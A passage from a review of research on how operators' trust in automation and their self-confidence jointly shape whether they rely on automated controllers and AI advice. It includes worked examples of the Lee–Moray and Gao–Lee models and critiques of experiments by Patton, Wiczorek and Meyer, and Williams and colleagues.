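Most participants were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so when their confidence moved towards the AI's, it moved further from their real accuracy. The same shift would have helped someone who was more confident than the AI. Telling people whether they were right weakened the effect, and their confidence in the last stage was then not significantly closer to the AI's than it had been at the start.

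The study had no control group without the AI, so we can't tell how confidence would have changed over 120 predictions without it. People often become surer of themselves with repetition, and for most participants here that would also have meant moving towards the AI's figure. Li and colleagues point out that some people who began above the AI's figure came down, which growing familiarity would not explain. But extreme ratings tend to become less extreme on a second measurement, which could also explain the drop.

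*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) uses this experiment to support a broader claim that AI help raises people's opinion of themselves to much the same level whatever their skill. The randomized part of Colombatto and colleagues' work, which assigned 300 people to plan events with or without AI advice, gives this some support. The advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. However, people gave these ratings just after finishing a plan, and those with advice may have been rating a plan that the AI had largely written.

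A machine can lower self-confidence too. PsyPost's *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* describes an experiment in which people judged the direction of moving dots alongside a partner. Both partners were computer programs that performed equally well, but people were less confident when they thought the partner was a machine. But *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) found no evidence that withholding some of an AI's advice changed how sure people were of their own first answers.

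Trust and self-confidence are distinct but not independent. If people rely on a machine more after it is changed, greater trust is not necessarily the cause, because the change may also have altered their self-confidence. Researchers need to measure both, preferably more than once.

### Which belief decides whether people take advice

Chong and colleagues concluded from their chess experiment that people's self-confidence, not their confidence in the AI, guided whether they accepted or rejected its suggestions. This was surprising because researchers had focused on trust for three decades. If they are right, designers who try to improve reliance by adjusting trust are targeting the wrong belief.

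Later experiments do not support such a strong claim. In Colombatto and colleagues' first study, 200 people chose whether to see AI advice for each of four events, and they asked for it 81% of the time. People were more likely to ask if they had more confidence in the AI and less likely if they had more confidence in themselves. The two effects were almost equal in size on a common scale (1.64 and −1.68).

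In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) found nearly the reverse of Chong's result. Their 240 participants used one simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images, and on each trial either accepted its output or acted on their own. Whether they accepted depended mainly on how accurate they believed the AI was. Self-confidence had a smaller effect or none. Biswas and colleagues report in the abstract that it reduced reliance among people with the same beliefs about the AI, but in the introduction that it did not.

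The tasks may explain the difference. Chess players had to commit to a move before they saw the AI's, which probably made them think about how sure they were. They also had good reason to hold firm views of their own chess ability. In the later experiment, the AI was better at some tasks than others, which gave people more reason to think about it. People also carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. A belief ten points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief three or four points higher in the next. Both beliefs seem to matter, and their relative weight seems to depend on the situation.

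### Correcting self-confidence

If people reject good advice because they overestimate their own ability, calibrating their confidence to their actual accuracy should help. Ma and colleagues tested this in three experiments with the same income-prediction task. In the first, 94 people made predictions with an AI that was right 75% of the time. People with worse-calibrated confidence ended up with wrong answers more often, both when the AI was right (a correlation of 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34).

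The second experiment compared ways of improving calibration among 241 people who worked without AI. One group had to give reasons why each prediction might be wrong, and another could bet up to ten coins on each prediction. A third group began with 20 practice predictions and learned after each one whether they had been right and whether they had been over- or underconfident. Giving reasons and practising with feedback both reduced the calibration error, but betting did not. People found giving reasons more mentally demanding, so the researchers used feedback in the final experiment.

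In that study, 57 people had the feedback session and 60 did not, and all of them then worked with the AI. When people disagreed with the AI, those who had received feedback were more likely to side with whichever of the two was more confident. Their final accuracy was also higher. They made fewer errors when the AI was right, which Ma and colleagues call a reduction in under-reliance, but not significantly fewer when it was wrong.

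It is unclear how much of this improvement came from calibration. The feedback session also gave people 20 extra rounds of practice with the answers supplied, and those who had it were more accurate even before they saw the AI's advice. They were right 78% of the time on their own, slightly more often than the AI. Someone who gets better at the task will make fewer errors when the AI is right, regardless of their self-confidence. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of reliance depend partly on skill. They also used a stricter measure, how often people gave the right final answer after first disagreeing with the AI, and the two groups did not differ significantly on it.

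Going with whichever answer has the higher confidence, the person's or the AI's, can also lead to errors. People with calibrated confidence made more errors than the others when the AI gave a wrong answer with high confidence or a right answer with low confidence. Well-calibrated self-confidence is therefore of limited use if the AI's stated confidence is misleading.

Ren's reflection prompt reduced a different error. Students using ChatGPT alone accepted 62.4% of its incorrect advice, while those who also had the prompt accepted 39.7%, without rejecting its advice indiscriminately. The prompt gave them no practice at the tasks, so greater skill is unlikely to explain the difference. It may have helped because it came after the advice, when students could still ask themselves how much of the answer was their own.

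## The rule that compares trust with self-confidence

The simplest proposal for how trust and self-confidence combine is that operators compare them. They use the machine when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and work by hand when they do not. *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics* (Williams, Yuh and Jain, 2023) traces this idea, the confidence-trust hypothesis, to a 1994 paper by Lee and Moray. Many later mathematical models that include both beliefs start from it, and *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) still describes trust and self-confidence as governing reliance decisions.

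### What the rule assumes

The comparison requires operators to have a view of both the machine's ability and their own ability at the same task. An operator who trusts the controller to keep the flow steady, but doubts their own ability to clear a blocked pipe, has beliefs that are relevant to different choices. A newcomer has no record of either party's performance and must rely on general impressions and other people's opinions. The two views need not be independent. Chong and colleagues' chess players lost confidence in themselves because of an AI's bad moves, but they still had some level of trust in the AI and of self-confidence when they chose their next move, which is all the rule requires.

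The rule also requires trust and self-confidence to be comparable on one scale. In an experiment, operators rate each with a number and the researchers subtract one rating from the other. This assumes that a point of trust counts as much as a point of self-confidence, although the questions differ and neither feeling has natural units. If someone rates themselves two points too low out of modesty, adding a constant to that person's score corrects the error, but no constant will help if trust has more influence on the choice than self-confidence does. The evidence on whether the two have equal influence is mixed. Colombatto and colleagues found that they had almost equal and opposite effects on whether people asked for AI advice, while Biswas and colleagues found that people's beliefs about the AI mattered much more than their beliefs about themselves.

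In 2000, Dzindolet and colleagues proposed a version of the rule that avoids the problem of units. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, Boardman and colleagues, 2003), a review for Europe's air traffic agency, says that in this version operators compare how reliable they think the automated aid is with how reliable they think they are by hand. Both are estimates of the same thing, such as 90% for the aid and 80% for themselves. However, this makes trust a belief about reliability, as in Riley's definition, rather than an attitude. The version also explains misuse and disuse, because operators do not know either reliability accurately and the comparison can favour the wrong option.

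The rule subtracts one rating from the other, so only the difference between them matters. It predicts that an operator who rates trust at 9 and self-confidence at 7 will behave exactly like one who rates them at 4 and 2. But the operator with the low ratings has little faith in either the automation or their own ability, and might sensibly slow the plant down or call a colleague, neither of which the rule includes as an option.

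Finally, the rule requires that the operator's choice depend on whether trust or self-confidence is greater. On a strict reading, operators who trust the machine even slightly more than themselves will rely on it completely, regardless of workload, orders or the effort of switching. The operator who leaves a distrusted pump on automatic because the heater is failing is a counterexample. On a looser reading, operators are more likely to rely on the machine the more their trust exceeds their self-confidence. Lee and Moray's results support the looser reading, although Williams and colleagues cite later experiments that contradict both.

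### Lee and Moray's test

The results come from Lee's dissertation, which describes four experiments with the simulated pasteurisation plant. In one experiment, operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their self-confidence in their own manual control. The experiment also recorded how they divided the work between automatic and manual control, to test whether the ratings corresponded to the use of each of the plant's three automatic controllers.

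Operators' use of automatic control was strongly correlated with the difference between their trust in the automation and their self-confidence. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, report that operators seldom used the automation for only part of a trial. They tended to leave it on throughout when trust was higher and off when self-confidence was higher. A logit function, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle, described this relationship better than a straight line.

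To follow the choice over time, Lee and Moray extended their earlier equation for trust:

% automatic(t) = φ₁ × automatic(t−1) + A₁ × (T − SC)(t) + A₂ × individual bias + a(t)

The left side is the percentage of trial t that the operator spends on automatic control. The term φ₁ × automatic(t−1) is the part of the previous trial's use of automatic control that carries over. T − SC is trust minus self-confidence, and A₁ is its weight in the choice. The individual bias is an operator's steady lean towards one mode regardless of the ratings, and A₂ is its weight. The last term, a(t), is random variation.

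The equation accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in use, depending on the controller. That is a close fit for human behaviour, but trust and self-confidence explain only part of it. The equation also includes use on the previous trial, which is enough to predict an operator who rarely switches. Measuring how much trust and self-confidence add would require comparing the equation with one that has only past use and individual bias.

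Lee's next experiment gives some reason to think that the bias term is more than a name for whatever the ratings failed to explain. It repeated the test with different faults, and the equation again described the operators' use of the automation. The operators' biases also corresponded to their general attitudes towards automation. Someone who disliked automation in general seems to have used it less in the experiment than their ratings alone would suggest.

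Kelly and colleagues also conclude from this line of work that trust falls because of properties of the system, such as real or apparent wrong diagnoses, while self-confidence falls because of the operator's own bad experiences, such as accidents. The same gap between trust and self-confidence can therefore arise in two ways.

Use is also a coarse measure because it doesn't show how closely operators monitor the automation. In Lee's final experiment, operators checked automation more often when they did not trust it. Two operators who both spend a whole trial on automatic would score 100%, even if one watches the controller for trouble throughout and has little attention left for the rest of the plant.

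### A worked example of inertia

In this equation, some of the previous trial's use carries over, so operators respond only gradually when their trust or self-confidence changes. Suppose φ₁ is 0.6, A₁ is 8 and the bias term adds a constant 10 in favour of automation (these values are invented). If an operator rates trust two points above self-confidence, use settles at 65%, because 0.6 × 65 + 8 × 2 + 10 = 65.

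If a fault then lowers trust to one point below self-confidence, use on that trial is 0.6 × 65 + 8 × (−1) + 10 = 41%. Use on later trials depends on whether the ratings recover.

| Trial | Use if the gap stays at −1 | Use if the gap returns to +2 after one trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the fault | 65% | 65% |
| The fault | 41% | 41% |
| One trial later | 26.6% | 50.6% |
| Two trials later | 18.0% | 56.4% |
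| Three trials later | 12.8% | 59.8% |
| Eventually | 5% | 65% |

The operator here still uses the automation for 41% of the trial in which they begin to trust it less than themselves, whereas under the strict rule they would switch to manual control at once. A one-point change in the gap between trust and self-confidence shifts use by 8 percentage points immediately but by 20 in the long run, so a researcher who looks only at the trial with the fault will underestimate its effect.

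As in the equation for trust, older events keep some influence. A dip that lasts one trial still lowers use by five percentage points three trials later.

The equation does not explain this inertia. Switching takes effort, and operators may continue with a mode out of habit. They may also be waiting to see whether a fault will pass, which is sensible in a plant where some faults do. An operator who switched at every brief fault would often take over pumps that had already recovered. But the same delay is harmful when the fault is permanent, and φ₁ has the same value in both cases.

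The equation only approximates the rule. If the gap in the example rose to five points, the equation would eventually give 125% use, which is impossible. It also has no switch at the point where trust and self-confidence are equal. With these coefficients, an operator with a gap of zero would settle at 25% use, and would need a gap of 1.25 points to use the automation half the time. The constant would have to be 20 for the operator to be neutral, so a constant of 10 is a lean away from automation, even though it is positive.

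A more serious problem with the 41% is that real operators mostly spent a trial in one mode or the other, so few would have behaved like the operator in the table. The figure makes more sense as an average over many operators, or as the chance that one operator will be on automatic. Operators may each switch suddenly but at different times from one another, so the average falls smoothly.

### Which mode comes first

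The gap between trust and self-confidence is an input to the equation, but it depends partly on how people first encounter the task. In 2003, De Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis published an experiment on how errors affect trust, self-confidence and the choice between manual and automatic route planning. It complements the pasteurisation plant research because many people have planned routes themselves. According to Patton, trust minus self-confidence was lower among people who began with the automation than among those who began by hand. If the rule is right, people who start with an automatic planner should later be less inclined to use it.

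This result can be consistent with the finding by Moray, Inagaki and Itoh that starting by hand raises self-confidence, even though higher self-confidence should by itself make the gap smaller. Suppose that planning routes by hand first raises people's self-confidence by one point but also teaches them how tedious the task is, so their trust in the automatic planner rises by two points. The gap then grows by one point. These numbers are invented, and the experiments differed in other ways, but the example shows that when a study reports only the gap, readers can't tell whether trust, self-confidence or both changed.

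### How a sudden switch can come from gradual beliefs

In 2006, Lee and Ji Gao published a model that still compares trust with self-confidence but also describes where each comes from and when the operator acts on the comparison. They based it on decision field theory, which the psychologists Busemeyer and Townsend published in 1993 to explain how people deliberate over a single choice.

In decision field theory, a person's attention moves back and forth between possible events, and their preference shifts with it. Gao and Lee illustrate this with an operator who may face either a fault in the automation or a fault that affects manual control. Choosing automatic control loses 500 if the automation has the fault and gains 500 if manual control does. Choosing manual control gains 200 in the first case and loses 200 in the second. Manual control therefore looks better by 700 while the operator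 is thinking only about an automation fault, and automatic control looks better by the same amount while they are thinking only about a manual fault. If they give 40% of their attention to an automation fault, the average favours automatic control by 140. Their preference fluctuates as their attention shifts, but it drifts towards automatic control until it crosses a threshold and they decide.

A plant operator decides repeatedly whether to rely on the automation, and each choice affects what they find out next. Gao and Lee therefore extended the theory to a series of linked decisions. Each step of their model works as follows.

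1. The operator updates a belief about how capable the automation is, and another about how capable they are by hand. If they can observe the performance of a mode, their belief moves part of the way towards its true capability. The fraction is 1/b₁, where b₁ is 1 for a perfectly clear display and larger for a poor one. If they cannot observe it, their belief drifts back towards their initial opinion by a fraction 1/b₀ of the distance.
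2. Trust moves towards the belief about the automation, and self-confidence towards the belief about manual control. For trust, the formula is T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n−1) + s × belief(n) + noise, where n is the current step. A small s means that the old level of trust persists for longer.
3. Trust minus self-confidence gives the operator's preference for automatic control.
4. The operator changes mode only if the preference crosses a threshold θ on the other side of zero. Someone on automatic switches to manual when the preference falls below −θ, and switches back when it rises above +θ.

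This model differs from the simple rule in having a band between −θ and +θ. Inside the band, the operator stays in the current mode even if the other mode now seems slightly better.

To illustrate the effect, suppose that a controller's capability falls from 1 to 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the operator's stays at 0.6. The other numbers are values that Gao and Lee used (b₁ = 2, s = 0.5 and θ = 0.27), and the example ignores the noise.

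| Step after the fault | Belief about the controller | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence | Mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | Automatic |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Automatic |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.00 | Automatic |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.15 | Automatic |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.25 | Automatic |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.29 | −0.31 | Manual |

The controller is worse than the operator from the moment of the fault. By step 3 the operator's trust in it is lower than their self-confidence, so under the simple rule they would take over. In Gao and Lee's model they wait until step 5 and then switch completely to manual control. The switch comes this long after the fault because the operator's belief lags behind the facts, their trust lags behind the belief, and their preference has to cross the whole band. An observer would see a sudden decision at step 5, although the operator's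 belief, trust and preference change gradually.

### How well the model fits

Gao and Lee compared the model with data from an experiment that K. A. See reported in 2002. Twenty-four people ran a simulated orange-juice pasteuriser and tried to produce as much as possible without burning or recycling juice. Each four-minute trial began under automatic control, and the operators could then switch between automatic and manual as they liked. Faults affected automatic control on one day and manual control on another, and they grew over ten trials. Some operators heard a continuous sound that varied with the state of the plant, while others heard unrelated noise.

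Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators and treated the informative sound as a clearer display, setting b₁ to 2 instead of 10. Across the four combinations of sound and fault order, the model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how much participants used the automation. When manual faults came first and participants heard the informative sound, the model's values also correlated with their ratings, at 0.90 for trust and 0.86 for self-confidence. With unrelated noise, the correlation for self-confidence fell to 0.47, largely because one participant lost confidence drastically when the faults began. That participant could have such a large effect because the comparison used the average ratings of only six people.

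People's ratings of their self-confidence fell only slightly when manual control developed faults, but rose considerably when faults in the automation led them to work by hand. A failing controller can therefore lower trust and also raise self-confidence, because it gives the operator successful practice at manual control. That practice makes the operator less likely to return to automatic control, even once the controller works again.

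The model also reproduced the S-shaped relationship from Lee and Moray's experiments. The curve that best fitted the simulated operators was

% chance of automatic = 100 / (1 + e^(−5.13 × (T − SC + 0.09)))

When trust and self-confidence are equal, the fitted curve gives a 61% chance of using automatic control. The chance rises to 88% if trust is 0.3 higher than self-confidence and falls to 25% if it is 0.3 lower. The small preference for automation comes from the bias that Gao and Lee gave their simulated operators. The curve fitted very well, with an R² of 0.97, but the data were the model's own output, so the fit confirms that the model generates the right shape and adds no new evidence about people.

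Gao and Lee chose several of the model's numbers by searching for values that matched See's data, so the percentages partly reflect tuning. They acknowledge that a good fit is not a sufficient test and that the model needs data from other tasks. Their results from changing one number at a time are more informative. In the condition where the model fitted best, at 79%, setting the threshold to zero reduced the fit to 6%, because the simulated operators then switched modes repeatedly within a trial. Raising it to 0.7 reduced the fit to 4%, because they never abandoned their first choice. Removing the lag between belief and trust lowered the fit only to 77%, and assuming a perfectly clear display raised it to 80%.

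These data therefore strongly support the threshold, but they give very little support to the claim that reliance lags because trust is slow to change. Trust may well be slow to change, as the ratings in other experiments suggest, but Gao and Lee could explain the operators' choices mainly by a reluctance to switch until the advantage was clear.

### Why some operators return to automation sooner

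The model may explain why earlier experiments had conflicting results. Lee and Moray's operators did not fully regain their trust in a pump after its faults stopped, while participants in studies by Riley and by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh returned to using automation as soon as it recovered. Gao and Lee suggest that the results differed because of what people could see when the automation was not in control.

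An air traffic controller can watch how well a radar is working even while refusing to act on it, but nobody can tell whether a photocopier's automatic sorter works without using it. In Gao and Lee's simulations, operators stopped relying on both kinds of automation at the same rate when faults developed. After the repair, operators who could observe the automation without using it began relying on it again sooner.

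Suppose the invented controller's capability returns to 1 just after the operator switches to manual. If the operator can still observe the controller, they return to automatic control five steps later. Otherwise, their belief recovers only by drifting towards their original good opinion, and they take about 90 steps to switch back when b₀ is 50, one of the values Gao and Lee tried.

The explanation is plausible, but Gao and Lee tested it by simulation and did not compare the two kinds of automation in an experiment with people. The earlier studies also used different tasks and faults. Starting each trial on automatic may be a simple remedy. See's procedure did this, which gave even the most sceptical operator a chance to notice that the controller had recovered.

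## How well the rule predicts what operators do

Lee and Moray's equation fitted their operators closely, but they tracked the same people through many trials on one simulated plant and used each person's past behaviour to help predict the next trial. Later researchers have mostly collected a few ratings from each of dozens or hundreds of people, then checked whether the ratings predict who uses the machine. The rule does much worse in these studies, partly because they compare different people instead of tracking how each person's behaviour changes from trial to trial.

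### Trust on its own

On average, people who trust a machine more rely on it only slightly more, which suggests that trust does not largely decide who does a task. Patton collected 25 correlations between rated trust and observed reliance from published experiments. They ranged from −0.23 to 0.71 and averaged about 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for roughly 2% of the variation in reliance. Patton and Wickens also call the average correlation across people "quite low" in their published review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (2024).

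The highest and lowest correlations are weak evidence because they came from small samples. The highest, 0.71, came from six people in one of Muir and Moray's experiments, and a sample that small is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to almost 1. The lowest came from 18 people in Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment. The largest sample, of 360 people, gave correlations of 0.30 and 0.09 for two kinds of automation. Judging by these results, trust ratings probably don't identify the people who will rely on a machine.

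Trust may still strongly affect each person. Suppose three operators run the same pump, and a fault lowers everyone's trust by three points (the numbers are invented).

| Operator | Trust before the fault | Use before | Trust after the fault | Use after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 60% | 6 | 30% |
| B | 7 | 90% | 4 | 60% |
| C | 5 | 60% | 2 | 30% |

Each operator cuts their use of the automation by ten percentage points for every point of trust they lose. But across the three operators, the correlation between trust and use is zero, both before the fault and after it. Operator A trusts the pump most but might use it less than B because A is also very good at manual control. C might give low ratings to everything. These differences hide the effect of trust when researchers compare people with each other, but mostly cancel out when they compare each person with themselves an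 hour earlier.

Experiments that change the automation give some evidence that trust and reliance change together. Patton and Wickens found that making automation more reliable raised both, although trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance. This doesn't prove that trust causes the change in reliance, because people could notice that a machine has improved and adjust their trust and their reliance separately. But Patton cites three studies in which trust seemed to explain part of the effect of reliability on reliance.

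In a US Army laboratory study, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), neither aviators' general tendency to trust technology nor their trust in the system predicted how they used its automation. Seventeen military aviators ran four simulated flying tasks at once, and for each task they could switch the automation on themselves or accept a prompt to do so. The automation was 70% reliable in some trials and 90% in others. Aviators were more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high, and more likely to switch the automation on themselves for tasks that changed continuously, such as tracking a target.

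Seventeen people are too few to rule out a weak link. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.15 in a simple comparison between people takes about 350 participants. The study also measured trust but not self-confidence, so it is evidence against predicting what operators do from trust alone, but it does not test the rule. The workload results challenge the rule more, because the rule does not include workload.

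### Adding self-confidence

Patton tested the full comparison in three experiments, all with automation that people could choose to switch on. About 150 students took part in the first, which simulated a warehouse. Participants watched a truck fill with packages on one side of the screen and had three seconds to dispatch it once it was full. They also matched four-letter package codes on the other side. The automation displayed "DISPATCH" to signal that the truck was full, and was right on 13 of 15 trucks. After trying the task with and without this aid, participants chose whether to have it for a whole block of trials. They chose once with easy codes and once with codes made of similar-looking letters.

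People who never chose the aid had much more confidence in themselves than trust in the aid. The gap was smaller among those who chose it once and smallest among those who chose it both times, as the looser version of the rule predicts. The strict version predicts behavior poorly, because average self-confidence was about a point higher than average trust on a ten-point scale, yet more than half of the participants switched the aid on.

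Harder codes made people worse at both tasks and raised their ratings of workload, but did not significantly affect their self-confidence or whether they chose the aid. This fits the idea that difficulty affects use only if people notice they are doing worse. Participants may instead have seen no connection between difficult codes and an aid that watched trucks.

In the experiment, people who first did the task by hand chose the aid more often than those who began with the aid, as de Vries and colleagues' earlier result would suggest. But the gap between self-confidence and trust was almost identical in the two groups, at 1.00 and 1.03 points, so something other than these two beliefs must have produced the difference in how often they chose the aid. Patton suggests that people who had struggled alone could see more clearly what the aid added.

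In the second experiment, 50 people steered a ship around a screen and tried to identify which of 5, 10, 15 or 20 other ships was hunting or shadowing them. An aid that highlighted suspicious ships raised accuracy from 26% to 43%, and participants could choose whether to use it in each of the last eight trials. Use of the aid had a correlation of 0.27 with trust minus self-confidence, barely higher than the 0.25 with trust alone, and neither was statistically significant. Patton counts this as support for the rule, which seems generous. Some participants with high trust and low self-confidence never used the aid, and people who were less accurate without it were no more likely to use it (r = 0.007).

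Use did not differ significantly across the four levels of difficulty, but it was higher with 20 ships (63%) than with 5 (52%) when Patton compared only the extremes. This is weak evidence because the comparison was chosen after the overall test found no significant difference. The third experiment gave much stronger evidence of the same effect. Eighty-six people did the ship task with 2, 15 or 28 ships and rated their trust and self-confidence after each block in which they had a choice.

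| Number of ships | Perceived difficulty (1 to 5) | Trust minus self-confidence | Use of the aid | Correlation between the gap and use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.37 | −0.11 | 45% | Not significant |
| 15 | 4.06 | 0.97 | 78% | 0.31 |
| 28 | 4.29 | 1.18 | 83% | 0.28 |

The averages followed the rule closely. With 2 ships, people trusted themselves and the aid about equally and used the aid nearly half the time. With 15 ships, their self-confidence fell, a gap opened between it and their trust in the aid, and use rose sharply. Between 15 and 28 ships, neither the gap nor use changed significantly. Individual choices were much harder to predict. Across all blocks, the gap correlated with use at 0.32, which accounts for about 10% of the variance. That was better than trust alone, at 0.12, but hardly better than self-confidence alone, at −0.28.

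### Workload as a rival explanation

More ships lowered people's self-confidence and increased their workload. Either change could have led them to use the aid, so a correlation between self-confidence and use cannot separate the two effects.

Patton planned to separate perceived difficulty from real difficulty by showing some people 2 ships and others 28 before a block with 15. The 15 ships should have seemed harder after 2 than after 28, but both groups rated them about equally difficult. The experiment therefore could not show what a change in perceived difficulty alone would do.

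In a regression that included all the measures, the number of ships and self-confidence each independently predicted use of the aid. Going from 2 ships to 15 multiplied the odds of using it by about 2.2, roughly the effect of losing 1.7 points of self-confidence on a five-point scale. Trust no longer had a significant effect once the number of ships was in the model, and neither did people's ratings of workload or difficulty. Patton nevertheless concludes in the abstract that perceived workload influenced use. Average perceived workload and average use do rise together, but the regression gives no reason to think that people who felt busier were more likely to switch the aid on.

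Self-confidence and difficulty therefore each have an effect that the other does not explain. People facing 15 ships may want to spend less effort, whatever they think of their ability.

Workload can also push trust and behaviour in opposite directions. In a 2018 study by Karpinsky and colleagues, as Patton describes it, people under higher workload trusted the automation less but also looked at it less. People who distrust a machine normally watch it more, but these participants probably had no attention to spare. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes two effects of a harder task on someone with a diagnostic aid. People may rely on the aid more because the task feels difficult, sometimes even when they would do better alone. But the aid may also make more mistakes on difficult cases, and if those mistakes are easy to see, people trust it less and rely on it less. When a study finds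 no overall effect of difficulty, these two effects may have cancelled each other out.

### Relying on a machine that one trusts less than oneself

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested a case in which the strict rule makes a clear prediction. Eighty students in Tel Aviv inspected simulated products and judged from the length of bars whether each was faulty. They first worked alone, then with an aid that showed a red cue for "sort out" or a green one for "pass". Half had an aid more accurate than they were, and half had a less accurate one. Within each group, half were told after every decision whether they had been right.

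The experiment measured accuracy as sensitivity, the ability to tell faulty products from good ones. The results below are converted from sensitivity into approximate percentages of correct decisions.

| Aid | Aid alone | Students alone | Together, without feedback | Together, with feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More accurate | 90% | 81% | 84% | 89% |
| Less accurate | 70% | 81% | 79% | 79% |

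After training, students trusted the better aid about as much as they trusted themselves (3.35 and 3.48 on a five-point scale). They trusted the worse aid much less, at 2.53. According to the strict rule, they should have ignored the worse aid, but its cues still influenced their decisions, and their performance fell. Feedback helped people with the better aid and led them to rely on it more, but it did not stop people with the worse aid from using it.

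Trust after training correlated with reliance on the green cues at 0.31, while self-confidence did not correlate significantly with reliance. The trust correlation covers both groups combined, and the students with the better aid both trusted it more and relied on it more. Differences between the two aids could therefore have produced much of the correlation, even if trust made no difference among students with the same aid.

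Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that the students treated the aid as a teammate. They compare their results with a 1997 study by Harvey and Fischer, in which experts accepted about 20% of novices' advice, perhaps because it seemed wrong to reject it all. Novices accepted no more than about 40% of the advice they received, even from people who knew more. If the students felt that both they and the aid should contribute, they would use a bad aid too much and a good one too little, which is what they did. Wiczorek and Meyer did not ask the students about teamwork, so this explanation still needs testing.

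It can also be reasonable to consult someone less accurate than oneself, because a second opinion can add information if its errors are different from one's own. A doctor might reasonably ask a less experienced colleague about an unclear scan, for example. The rule doesn't account for this because it treats the decision as a choice between one party and the other. The students' lower accuracy suggests that they gave the cues too much weight, but giving them some weight may still have been right.

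People also report some reliance on machines they barely trust. Participants in *When To Seek Help* (2024) supervised a robot and rated how much they had relied on it on an 11-point scale. The best-fit line put reliance at 3.27 when trust was zero. Ratings also varied more when trust was low, so low trust was a poor predictor of how much people thought they had relied on the robot.

### Four combinations of trust and self-confidence

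Williams and colleagues built a model that, unlike the simple rule, distinguishes people who are high in both trust and self-confidence from people who are low in both. Their 340 participants played an online game, using a mouse to guide a penguin past six obstacles. An "automation assistant" made the penguin respond more or less strongly to the mouse, which helped some players and hindered others. Players chose whether to have it on before each of ten rounds, and rated their trust and self-confidence from 0 to 100 after each round. The researchers changed the strength of the assistance after the fifth round to shift these ratings.

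In the model, a player is in one of four hidden states, defined by whether trust is high or low and whether self-confidence is high or low. Each state has its own probability that the player will turn the assistance on.

| State | What the simple rule predicts | Chance of turning the assistance on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low trust, high self-confidence | Play without it | 10% |
| Low trust, low self-confidence | No clear preference | 51% |
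| High trust, high self-confidence | No clear preference | 89% |
| High trust, low self-confidence | Use it | 50% |

Only the top row clearly fits the rule. Players with high trust and high self-confidence nearly always used the assistance, although the difference between the two beliefs was small. Under the rule, players who trusted the assistance but doubted themselves should have used it most, but they turned it on only half the time. So among players with high trust, those with more self-confidence relied on the assistance more.

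The model also has transition probabilities, which give the chance of moving from one state to another between rounds. They depend on the player's current state, the strength of the assistance, and whether the player's collisions and finishing time went up or down. Take a player with high trust and low self-confidence who has the weakest assistance and improves on both measures. The model gives a 73% chance that trust will fall and an 18% chance that self-confidence will rise. It treats these changes as independent, so the probabilities of the four possible next states are:

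- low trust and low self-confidence: 0.73 × 0.82 = 60%
- low trust and high self-confidence: 0.73 × 0.18 = 13%
- high trust and low self-confidence: 0.27 × 0.82 = 22%
- high trust and high self-confidence: 0.27 × 0.18 = 5%

Weighting each state's chance of reliance by these figures gives a 48% chance that the player will use the assistance in the next round.

Williams and colleagues interpret the transitions as signs of whom players credited or blamed. Confident players who improved on both measures tended to stay confident and keep the same level of trust. Players with low trust and low self-confidence who got worse almost always moved to high trust while their self-confidence stayed low, as if they blamed themselves.

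These interpretations are less certain than the table makes them look. The researchers fitted the model to players' choices and self-confidence ratings, but not to their trust ratings. They then labelled the hidden states as high or low trust partly by assuming that people who trust the assistance use it more. That works when self-confidence is high, because the chances of reliance in the two trust states are 10% and 89%. When self-confidence is low, the chances are 51% and 50%, so reliance gives almost no basis for deciding which state is high trust. Some of the transitions between these two low-self-confidence states are also hard to believe. With medium or strong assistance, a bad round changes low trust into high trust at least 98% of the time, and high trust into low trust more than 99% of the time. It seems more likely that the model could not tell the two states apart than that people's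 attitudes alternate like this.

The players' own ratings, which do not depend on these labels, support part of the finding. Players who rated both their trust and self-confidence highly used the assistance often and had few collisions. When trust was low, players with low self-confidence were 12% more likely to use the assistance than those with high self-confidence. So self-confidence seems to reduce reliance when people distrust a machine, but does not stop them from using one they trust. Someone who plays well with the assistance on may rate both the assistance and themselves highly.

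The researchers compared how well the model and the simple rule predicted players' choices, using a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The model scored 0.72 and the rule 0.58. The comparison favored the model, which had 152 adjustable numbers and could learn from a player's earlier choices, while the rule used only the current difference in ratings. A rule that gave trust and self-confidence separate weights might have scored much closer to the model. Still, 0.58 is a poor score, particularly for predicting whether players switched the assistance on or off.

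### Replies in defence of the rule

In reply to Wiczorek and Meyer, Patton points out that agreeing with an aid that is always present is different from choosing to switch one on. Lee and Moray developed the rule for controllers that replaced manual control, so a person could not use both at once. This is a good reply to the alarm experiment, where partial reliance was possible and perhaps sensible. It does not address the penguin game, where players made an on-off choice and the rule still predicted it badly.

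One could add to this reply that the penguin's assistant never took over the steering, so players who turned it on kept playing and did not have to choose between trusting it and trusting themselves. Patton's aids also left the action to the person, since they only highlighted ships or announced full trucks. This argument would protect the rule, but only by limiting it to machines that take over a task completely, which would also exclude Patton's experiments from the evidence for the rule.

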